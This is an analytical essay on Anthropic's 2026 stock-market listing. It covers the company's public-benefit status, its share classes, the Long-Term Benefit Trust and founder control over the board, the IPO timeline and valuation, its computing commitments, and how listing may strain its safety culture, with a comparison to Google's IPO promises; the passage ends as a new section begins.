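Anthropic's prospectus lists "a culture that promotes a low-ego, truth-seeking environment" among the company's core advantages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But a culture lasts only while enough people hold to it, and most of Anthropic's staff are new, while those who have been there longest can increasingly afford to leave. Shareholders can change even faster. Anthropic chose its investors before the listing, but now a fund that bought shares because of the mission can sell them in seconds to one that doesn't care about it.

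Amodei and his co-founders therefore also wrote the mission into the company's charter, which binds people whether or not they believe in the mission. Although a charter can't make anyone care about safety, it can determine who chooses the directors, and the directors can replace the chief executive.

### What the directors must weigh

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's public purpose. Anthropic lists all three on the front page of the prospectus.

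Gadinis (2026) cites a July ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, contrasted the two kinds of company. A traditional corporation's directors must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while those of a public benefit corporation must also weigh other people's interests.

The difference between an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation is smaller in everyday decisions than it sounds. Directors of an ordinary company can refuse to sell a risky product by arguing that a disaster would cost shareholders more in the long run, and judges seldom second-guess them. The difference matters most when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much that the directors would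 have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused.

Forcing directors to honour the public purpose is much harder. Under Delaware's statute, informed directors with no personal interest in a decision satisfy the balancing duty as long as at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty, so anyone else harmed by a dangerous model would need a different kind of claim.

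To sue over the duty, stockholders must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. The IPO therefore made suing far easier. At the valuation investors paid in May, 2% of Anthropic was worth $19.3 billion. Now $2 million of stock is enough, which is 24,097 shares at the offer price. Many employees will own that much once they hold their shares outright, so an engineer who thought the board had abandoned the mission could sue it alone. She would probably lose unless the directors had a conflict of interest or had barely considered the question.

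The law permits directors to put the mission first but hardly compels them to. A board that released a dangerous product after carefully discussing how to balance the competing interests would have nearly as good a defence as one that refused to release it. The company must report to stockholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but Delaware doesn't require an outside audit.

The listed public benefit corporations that ABC News names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than Anthropic, so their experience offers little guidance. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

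### Five kinds of share

Since the legal duty is so loose, much depends on who picks the directors. Anthropic has seven board seats and five classes of common stock, and each class separates voting rights from economic rights differently.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
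| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

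The general vote covers most shareholder decisions but not the Trust's four seats, so it would be wrong to add the Trust's power to the founders' 50.1% as if both were parts of the same vote.

Class F matters because the seven founders together own only about a tenth of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. If the founders give away 80% of their equity as promised, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the votes. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute their voting power.

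Founder LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that Benjamin Mann, whom many accounts also call a co-founder, is not a member. A majority of the members decides how the LLC votes, so any four of them control the Class F share.

Class N shares keep some powerful companies from voting. Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. With Class A shares, they would be the largest outside voters in a company that buys much of its computing power from them. They still have influence through their contracts, which cover matters such as when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner adds that nobody has shown a supplier using those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

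Anthropic also put the 846.8 million Class N shares that Lichtenberg mentions into a fund it owns. At the offer price, they are worth $70 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups of people. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline.

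Class F makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. A controlled company is one in which a single person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, and it doesn't have to have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. Anthropic may not need the exemption, since the Trust can supply an independent majority by itself.

### When shareholders want a product the board thinks unsafe

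Suppose Anthropic has a model that could earn $20 billion a year. The board thinks it is unsafe and refuses to release it, but every outside shareholder wants it released.

Outside shareholders can't replace the directors. They have no vote on the Trust's four seats. Class A shares carry at most 49.9% of the vote for the other three, and the founders own some of those shares. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock in the prospectus that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

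Outside shareholders might win board seats only if most of the founders can't agree on how to cast the Class F vote. The vote would then follow the split among Class A shares, which might give outside shareholders up to three seats. The Trust's directors would still outnumber theirs if all four of the Trust's seats were full.

A lawsuit would be no more promising, since informed and disinterested directors are allowed to put safety ahead of money. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share on the market without gaining control. Shareholders' remaining option is to sell. If enough of them did, the share price would fall, which would make new stock a less useful way to raise money and cost employees a great deal. Investors could therefore still put pressure on the board through the company's employees.

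This case also assumes that the board gets to decide. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, couldn't tell from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told him he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for deferring to the board. A board can overrule management on almost anything, but only if it learns of the question in time.

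OpenAI's arrangement is clearer on this point. Its agreement with California's attorney general lets a safety committee of its controlling non-profit halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, warned Stokel-Walker that many of the non-profit's directors also sit on the commercial company's board.

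### When the founders and the Trust disagree

Suppose the founders want to release the model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The trustees can't veto the release, because the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can give advice and choose directors.

The trustees would first try to persuade the directors they had already elected. If those directors sided with the founders, the trustees could remove them and elect others. The new directors could then outvote the three the trustees had not elected, order the company to hold the model back and, as a last resort, dismiss Amodei. This takes time, and a company can release a model in an afternoon, so the threat is more useful if everyone knows about it long before the argument starts.

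Before the IPO, Anthropic had to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong.

The Trust's four of seven board seats may not give it full control of a majority. One of the four carries an additional approval requirement, according to Zinner's chart of the voting rights. If the trustees need someone else's consent to fill that seat, they fully control only three.

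Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees join them, which would give them a stronger option than arguing over one seat. The filing's front page is consistent with his reading but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic writes there that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the company's directors, and that Class E will vote on "certain limited matters". Popular AI calls those matters "specified protections". In September, The Information reported that employees would have tie-breaking votes on some issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

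Class E probably gives employees a vote on changes the founders can't make alone, such as changes to the Trust's powers. The founders' 50.1% already decides every ordinary vote, so a separate employee vote would add little there. On that interpretation, founders and employees together could weaken or remove the Trust, but they couldn't reverse one of its appointments just because they disliked the director. The founders would need employees' support to change the Trust, which gives the trustees some protection.

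An override is not new, although the people who can use it seem to have changed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. It also described a Harvard paper by Fried and Reiter, who preferred Anthropic's design to OpenAI's but didn't think it had solved the conflict between mission and money. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, criticized Anthropic for never showing that the Trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

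Employees may protect the mission better than outside investors would, since Anthropic tries to hire people who believe in it. But employees also own shares, and nearly all are millionaires on paper. If the trustees blocked a product and the share price fell by a fifth, the employees deciding whether to keep the Trust would have lost about a fifth of that wealth because of it.

OpenAI's staff faced something similar in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, while many were waiting to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The employees had no formal vote, but their threat to resign was enough to bring him back. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat whatever Class E lets them do, so the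 trustees' power over Amodei depends in part on what thousands of employees think of him. They can hear from him every two weeks, but most may never have heard a trustee speak.

### What happens as founders leave

The Class F share expires if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, Lichtenberg reports. Until then it keeps its 50.1%, so each remaining founder gains influence when another leaves. Controlling the share takes four people when the LLC has seven members, three when it has five, and two when it has three. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, the two siblings could together outvote all the other shareholders combined.

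If one more founder then left, the founders' control would end after three months. Ordinary Class A shareholders would elect three directors, and the Trust, whose share never expires, would keep its four. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. The Trust would at least have the decisive say over who runs the company, and would no longer have to worry about founders rallying the staff against it.

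This structure is the best answer to the worry that Anthropic relies too much on its founders. It gives control to people who know the company well for as long as they stay, then passes it to trustees with no financial stake rather than to heirs or public shareholders. But the founders are mostly in their thirties and forties, and nothing requires them to leave, so the handover could be decades away, long after Amodei expects the most important decisions about AI to be made.

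### Who the trustees are and what they have done

The Trust has places for five trustees, and four were serving when the prospectus came out:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help manage GiveWell, which assesses how much good charities do.
- Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank in Washington, the Center for a New American Security.
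- Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

Anthropic set up the Trust as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. They choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. This keeps shareholders out of the choice, but trustees with a shared blind spot could keep appointing people who have it too.

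The founders helped to choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". That seems fair, because a trustee who holds no shares has one less reason to favour profit but may still find it awkward to dismiss the directors of a company whose founders she admires.

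Anthropic says its trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three well, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) objects to Fontaine in particular, arguing that his place on the Trust lets the national security establishment have a voice in Anthropic without buying the company.

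Jacobin's complaint is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms in February, and one trustee's background doesn't show how he votes. Mowshowitz's criticism is more serious. Choosing good directors takes judgement about people more than technical skill, but to decide when to use the Trust's power, the trustees might have to recognise that a model is dangerous while executives insist it is fine. They could ask outside experts, provided they know what to ask.

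Appointing directors is the only power the Trust is publicly known to have used. It began with one of five board seats in 2023 and gained more over time. On 14 April 2026, it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. He answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust had really reached the majority Anthropic promised by September 2027.

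The Trust's majority lasted about a month. In May, Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned, and the Trust still hadn't replaced him in early October, according to loops. This left three directors the Trust had elected (Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan) and three others (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected). The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for several months, while Anthropic prepared to go public and redesigned its share classes, Dario Amodei held the casting vote on a board that the Trust supposedly controlled.

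He may never have needed that vote, because boards usually agree, and the trustees may have been taking care over an important choice. But they could have ended the tie at any time by filling the seat, and leaving it empty through the company's largest change of governance is a poor sign. The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release. Its critics take this as evidence that it doesn't act on safety, but it may equally have given advice in private or never seen anything bad enough to act on.

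Outsiders can't tell which, and Anthropic could have made that much easier. In October, loops called on it to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which may limit how the Trust chooses directors. It would help more if the trustees reported each year how often they had met and whether they had objected to any major decision, because outsiders could then treat a lack of reported objections as evidence that there were none.

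### Insulation and its price

Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that every important way corporate law holds directors to account pushes them to favour stockholders' financial interests. This does little harm when a company's mistakes mostly hurt its own customers and investors. But a dangerous AI model could hurt people who never bought anything from Anthropic, much as a factory's pollution hurts its neighbours. Anthropic therefore wants people who don't gain from a rising share price to hold some of the power over its board.

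The argument supports the Trust better than it supports Class F, because trustees have no financial stake, whereas the founders will still be billionaires after giving away 80% of their shares. Anthropic justifies trusting the founders by describing them in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, 2026). They do have a record of turning down money. Gadinis cites a letter in the prospectus in which they describe holding back their most capable model until they had built adequate safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors".

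However, they did this before Class F existed, when private investors could have objected and evidently didn't stop them. The special share protects the founders' ability to make such choices under less patient shareholders, but it protects bad choices equally well. If the founders decided next year that winning the race justified releasing something unsafe, shareholders who disagreed would be as powerless as those in the earlier example who wanted more profit. Only the Trust could stop the founders, and it might have to contend with the employees too.

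Founder control is common among technology companies, and investors in those companies have mostly done well. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of very promising companies can more easily demand special votes, which may explain much of the gap. The figures measure returns to shareholders and don't measure whether founder control protects a public purpose.

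The structure may have another weakness, unrelated to shareholders. The US government can take private property if it pays fair compensation, and *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that it might be able to take control of Anthropic for far less than the company's market value. The price could be disputed because the two shares that choose the whole board, Classes T and F, carry no right to profits. A seizure is unlikely and would end up in court. Still, few companies have had a dispute with the Pentagon as bitter as Anthropic's, and concentrating control in two shares makes it easier to seize, even though it also makes it easier to defend.

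Even a well-protected board can't refuse something it doesn't know about. Gadinis thinks Anthropic has made rules and explained its decisions well, but that its monitoring still leaves it vulnerable. He writes that in corporate scandals from Enron to the crypto exchange FTX, insiders knew what was wrong well before outsiders did. The directors the Trust elects learn about a model's test results largely from executives who report to Daniela Amodei. A researcher who took a worrying result straight to one of those directors could do more for the mission than another class of shares would.

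## Selling shares to the public: the steps, the $2 trillion valuation and the new pressures

Anthropic went public mainly to pay for computing power. On 13 November 2026, in a conversation streamed to investors, Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, that the company's bets on computing were the biggest reason to list now. He also said he was in no particular hurry about the month or day, as 梁 (2026) reports in *1280000000000美元，Anthropic一夜杀疯*.

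### Bills that don't depend on sales

Training AI models and running them for customers takes enormous numbers of chips, and Anthropic has promised to pay for computing capacity for years ahead. The prospectus of 26 October put these commitments at $637 billion (Fried, 2026, *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*). An amendment about a week later gave $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and 梁 gives $900.9 billion at the time of the listing. New contracts probably account for most of the increase, though the three figures may not cover exactly the same commitments.

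About $70.7 billion of the total falls due within a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. Annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). If revenue stayed at that level for a year, the payments due would take up 87% of it.

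Sales are also much less certain than the payments. Fried notes that many customers pay by usage and haven't committed to more than a year, while Anthropic owes minimum payments however much capacity it uses. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The SpaceX contract is more flexible. Payments could reach $3.1 billion a month and $120.5 billion by the end of 2029, but either company can cancel with 90 days' notice.

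Anthropic had plenty of cash. Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Most of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months, $94.3 billion, came from changes in the value of items in the accounts. Mowshowitz attributes the first-half loss to the same kind of change. As the company became more valuable, so did notes that were due to turn into its shares, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

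Anthropic could therefore have waited a year or so to list, and the reason to list now is the spending due in later years. Cirrone and Chu (2026) point out in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the IPO money covers the first year of computing costs, but later contracts that Anthropic can't cancel will be harder to pay for. Including all its earlier cash, Anthropic has roughly $250 billion, or 28% of what it has promised to spend. The rest has to come from customers or more fundraising.

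These contracts may limit Amodei more than his shareholders do. The founders can outvote other shareholders, but Anthropic must make the minimum payments regardless. Just before trading began on 19 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would control how fast it trained and released its models, and take as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe. If it held back an important model for three months, it would still owe nearly $18 billion for computing over that period. The IPO money makes such a delay affordable, but a two-year delay in which customers moved to rivals would be much harder to afford.

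### From the confidential draft to the first trade

| Date in 2026 | Step | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft of the prospectus | No price or number of shares |
| 26 October | Public prospectus | No price or number of shares |
| 10 November | Price range | 825 million shares at $70 to $78 |
| 17 November | Last amendment before the sale | Same as on 10 November |
| 18 November | Final price | 980 million shares at $83, or $81.3 billion |
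| 19 November | First day of trading | Opens at $111.50, closes at $97.17 |
| 20 November | Sale completed | 1.127 billion shares, or $93.5 billion, and a separate $26.0 billion private sale |

Anthropic filed confidentially, which let the SEC examine its accounts before competitors could read them. It could also have dropped the plan without publishing anything about its finances. In June, Anthropic said the draft gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions.

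A company that files this way must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of meetings in which executives pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic launched its roadshow exactly 15 days after publishing, so although Amodei felt no hurry about the date, the company moved as fast as the rules allowed once its finances were public. It did so even though the Nasdaq had fallen 5.5% the week before, as investors worried that the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would bring stricter regulation of AI.

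A price range guides investors' bids while the banks collect orders. On 9 November, an Anthropic representative emailed bankers terms of about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80 each, then wrote again to say the figures were wrong, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The terms filed the next day offered slightly fewer shares at a slightly lower price range. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic reserved 20% of the offering for individual investors.

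Demand was stronger than the price range implied. On the evening before trading began, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the final price was $5 above the top of the range. Anthropic also added 155 million shares to the sale. With the higher price and the extra shares, it raised 26% more than the maximum under the earlier terms.

Amodei could probably have asked a higher price for the shares, since they first traded at $111.50. He told Dimon he was most struck by the advice never to let your company be worth a dollar more than its true value, and he compared it to a rule inside Anthropic about promising less and delivering more. This is one of the few times he has linked the IPO directly to the company's culture. At the first day's close, the shares Anthropic had sold were worth $15.6 billion more than it received for them. But a week later the market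 price was below $83, so it wasn't clear that the buyers had got a bargain.

The number of shares grew again after the pricing because of a standard arrangement with the banks. The banks sell 15% more shares than the company has offered, and have an option to buy the extra shares from the company at the IPO price. If the share price drops, they buy the shares on the market instead, which supports the price. Anthropic's share price rose, and the banks used the whole option, buying 147 million shares.

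Seven business partners also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at $83 each. Anthropic lists them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or sell computing capacity. Some of their money will presumably return to them as payment for chips and computing capacity.

### The first two weeks of trading

The shares hit their first-day high at the opening trade. They fell to about $97 within half an hour, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite lost 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed 13% below their opening price.

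The following week, the price fell as low as $73.85. It then recovered quickly, rising 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December the shares traded at $118.86 shortly after the market opened, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026). They reached $123.18 later that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

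None of these rises brought Anthropic any money. It received about $118 billion before fees, with $91.6 billion from the public sale and $26.0 billion from its partners, and that amount won't change unless it sells more shares. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the great majority that nobody sold. A higher price helps the company indirectly, because it can pay staff and suppliers with fewer shares.

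Reports in August often gave the two figures together. Stanciuc described plans to raise around $100 billion and, separately, investors' estimates that the company would be worth at least $2 trillion. The fundraising forecast proved quite accurate, but whether the valuation estimate did depends on how the company's value is calculated.

### Where the $2 trillion came from

The six Anthropic backers who spoke to the Financial Times in August derived the $2 trillion valuation from expected sales. They expected annualised revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026, so the valuation would be 17 to 20 times sales. Dina calculated that it was 43 times the latest revenue figure Anthropic had disclosed, and noted that investors were paying about 55 times revenue for companies such as Palantir. One backer called 30 times sales "the incredibly low end" and valued Anthropic at $3 trillion.

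These people owned the shares and would profit from a high price, so their estimate deserved some caution. As the estimate spread, it was repeated without its source. Fortune (2026) summarised the report under the heading "Anthropic targets $2 trillion IPO in October", but mentioned in the text that the company hadn't formally settled on a valuation.

By late October, Reuters had reported talk of a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and Bloomberg of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Valuation Reports Range From $1.5 Trillion to $2 Trillion* (2026). Parekh describes the talk falling to about $1 trillion before the official range brought it back up to between $1.26 trillion and $1.4 trillion. Part of that apparent drop may come from differences in how many shares each source counted. At $78 a share, the top of the range, Dealroom's count gave a valuation of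 $1.02 trillion and Fortune's gave $1.4 trillion.

The IPO price still fell well short of the backers' forecast, mainly because buyers in November were willing to pay less for each dollar of sales than the backers had hoped in August. Slower growth explains little of the gap. Growth slowed in the third quarter, but annualised revenue then rose by about $10 billion in October. At that pace it would end the year at around $101 billion, just inside the range the backers had assumed.

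### Whether Anthropic reached it

Reported values for the company at the first day's close range from $1.27 trillion to about $1.75 trillion, although all are based on the same share price of $97.17.

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $97.17 | Price at which the total passes $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares, 10 November filing | 13.09 billion | $1.27 trillion | $153 |
| Existing shares, final prospectus | About 13.2 billion | $1.28 trillion | $152 |
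| The same, plus the banks' extra shares | About 13.35 billion | $1.30 trillion | $150 |
| All of those, plus employees' options and RSUs | About 16.15 billion | $1.57 trillion | $124 |
| "Fully diluted" | About 18.0 billion | $1.75 trillion | $111 |

Bot Mutiny took the first count from the filing. 梁 used the second and noted that it left out the banks' extra shares; the 13.2 billion here is calculated from that $1.28 trillion. The $1.3 trillion in Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) fits either the second or the third count. The highest figure appears in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story that also gives a valuation of $2.01 trillion at the opening. Both figures imply about 18.0 billion shares.

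Options and RSUs cover 2.8 billion shares, according to the final prospectus, so they explain only part of the gap between 13.35 billion and 18.0 billion shares. The rest may include the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's own public-benefit fund and shares the company has set aside for future employees.

Investors normally compare listed companies by the value of their existing shares. By that measure, Anthropic has never been worth $2 trillion, and its share price would have to rise more than a fifth above its 3 December high to reach that value. If options and RSUs are included, the 3 December high was less than a dollar below the share price needed for a $2 trillion valuation.

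The fully diluted count is the fairer test of the August forecast, because the backers were comparing the IPO with a private funding round, and such rounds usually use that count. By this measure, the IPO price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, a quarter below the $2 trillion forecast. The valuation passed $2 trillion at the opening trade, but only briefly. The shares had closed above that level by 2 December, when they ended the day at about $111.80, and at the next day's high the company was worth $2.2 trillion.

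### What a listing changes inside the company

Anthropic must now publish its results every quarter. Analysts will forecast those results, and shares often fall when a company misses the forecast, even if its results are otherwise good. When Anthropic's profit turned into a loss in the third quarter, it was still private and could explain the change to a few large investors. If that happens again, thousands of traders will react within minutes, and employees will see the reaction on their phones.

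The share price is likely to distract employees anyway. The options and RSUs listed in the final prospectus average about 528,000 shares per employee. A holding of that size gained $26 million between the low in late November and the high on 3 December, a period of ten days at most.

The mix of owners will change too. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) reports that the shares are about to join the Nasdaq 100 index. Funds that track the index will then buy them automatically, whatever their managers think of Anthropic's mission or its caution. These funds seldom sell in a panic. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic is now AI's bellwether*, thinks the listing has opened a "show me the money, for real" era for the whole industry.

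Shareholders can also sue. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can claim damages for an important false statement or omission in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to mislead them. These suits often follow a sharp fall in the share price. If Anthropic delayed a model because of a safety problem and the shares dropped, lawyers would ask when the company first knew about the problem.

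That threat can improve safety by giving a company a reason to disclose bad news early. In its November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which is roughly a doubling of the normal pace. Anthropic might have published this anyway, but the IPO gave it a legal reason to do so promptly. The threat might also lead lawyers to advise employees to write down fewer of their worries, which would be bad for a company that does much of its arguing on Slack.

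The best-known evidence on quarterly earnings pressure is *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), a survey of 401 financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal. About 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some long-term value. The questions were hypothetical, but executives had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

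Safety testing is easy to cut in this way, because customers and analysts wouldn't notice for a long time if a testing team were a tenth smaller. But Anthropic's investors currently care more about growth than quarterly profit, so the pressure is more likely to be on release dates. Releasing a model on 28 March instead of 4 April adds a few days of sales to the first quarter, and the finance department will know how much those sales are worth.

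### Whether listed companies keep their word

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales studied the link between listing and culture more directly in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015). They used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which questions employees at more than 1,000 American firms. They measured integrity by how strongly employees agreed that management's actions match its words and that management is honest and ethical in its business practices.

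Guiso and colleagues looked at the websites of the large companies in the S&P 500 index and found that most proclaimed values such as innovation, integrity and respect. Proclaiming a value had no detectable connection with performance, but firms whose employees saw them as having more integrity were more profitable and more highly valued by investors.

Listed firms scored lower on integrity than private ones, and traditional measures of corporate governance made little difference. The three economists suggest that breaking an inconvenient promise brings a company an immediate, visible gain, while the benefits of being trusted come later and are hard for outsiders to measure. Managers whom investors judge by the share price will therefore tend to favour the immediate gain.

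This is probably the finding in the research on culture that is most relevant to Anthropic, but it has several weaknesses. Firms volunteered for the surveys, often to get onto a list of the best places to work, so companies with miserable staff are probably missing. Employees may have given more favorable answers for the same reason. And because companies choose when to go public, some of the gap may have existed before they did so.

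The measure also concerns honesty in general, so a company could score well by being candid with its staff and still take reckless risks with the public. But matching actions to words is very close to what Amodei says he wants from his talks to staff, so a fall in that score would be a bad sign by his own standard. Because advertised values predicted nothing, the seven values on Anthropic's website are no evidence either way.

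The usual measures of governance don't capture an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which trustees elect most of the board. It might protect integrity where ordinary governance doesn't. Google tried a simpler arrangement, and after 22 years the results are fairly clear.

### What became of Google's promises

Before Google's IPO in August 2004, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin wrote prospective shareholders a letter they called an "owner's manual". It began by warning that Google was "not a conventional company" and didn't intend to become one. They promised to make risky long-term investments even when these hurt quarterly earnings, and repeated the company's motto, "Don't be evil". They also refused to give earnings forecasts, comparing managers who chase short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scale every half hour.

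Page and Brin backed these promises with several measures. Insiders' shares carried ten votes each, so public shareholders could not outvote them. Google sold the IPO shares through an auction open to ordinary investors, partly to set a fair price and avoid a jump on the first day of trading. The letter also described "20% time", which let employees spend a fifth of their working hours on their own projects.

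Google's auction disappointed, and few large companies have copied it. Google had to cut its expected share price from at least $108 to $85, and the shares still rose 18% on the first day, about as much as Anthropic's did under the usual method.

Google's founders have kept control of the company. In 2014 Google created a class of non-voting shares so that it could keep issuing stock without diluting the founders' votes. Page and Brin still held about 51% of the votes when they gave up their executive jobs in 2019. Google also still refuses to forecast its earnings. Both practices were easy to keep because Page and Brin had a majority of the votes and only had to reject any change.

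Google was worse at keeping promises that depended on thousands of managers. By 2013, journalists were reporting that engineers needed their managers' permission for 20% time and seldom got it, although Google denied that the practice was dead. In 2018 Google moved "Don't be evil" from the opening of its code of conduct to the last line. It also pledged that year not to design AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025. The founders had enough votes to prevent all of this and evidently chose not to.

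Investors could also apply pressure without votes. In November 2022 the fund TCI wrote publicly to Google's parent company, Alphabet, complaining that it had too many employees and paid them too much. Two months later, Alphabet announced that it would cut 12,000 jobs. The letter was not the only cause, since advertising had slowed and other technology companies were also cutting staff.

The stock market isn't to blame for all of these changes either. Google grew from about 3,000 employees at the end of 2004 to more than 100,000 in 2019, and a private company of that size might have lost its informal habits just as quickly. But Google had a large advantage over Anthropic because it was already comfortably profitable when it listed and owed far less than $900 billion, so Page and Brin could ignore a bad quarter. Although Amodei has more protection from shareholders than they did, he has far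 less room to miss a payment.

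## Keeping safety promises and hearing dissent when rivals are close

A company with no serious rivals can promise to hold back a dangerous product with little risk of losing customers, who have nowhere else to go. If a competitor is two months behind, the company might lose those customers for good by keeping the same promise. Employees therefore learn most about whether their leaders meant a promise when competition is strong.

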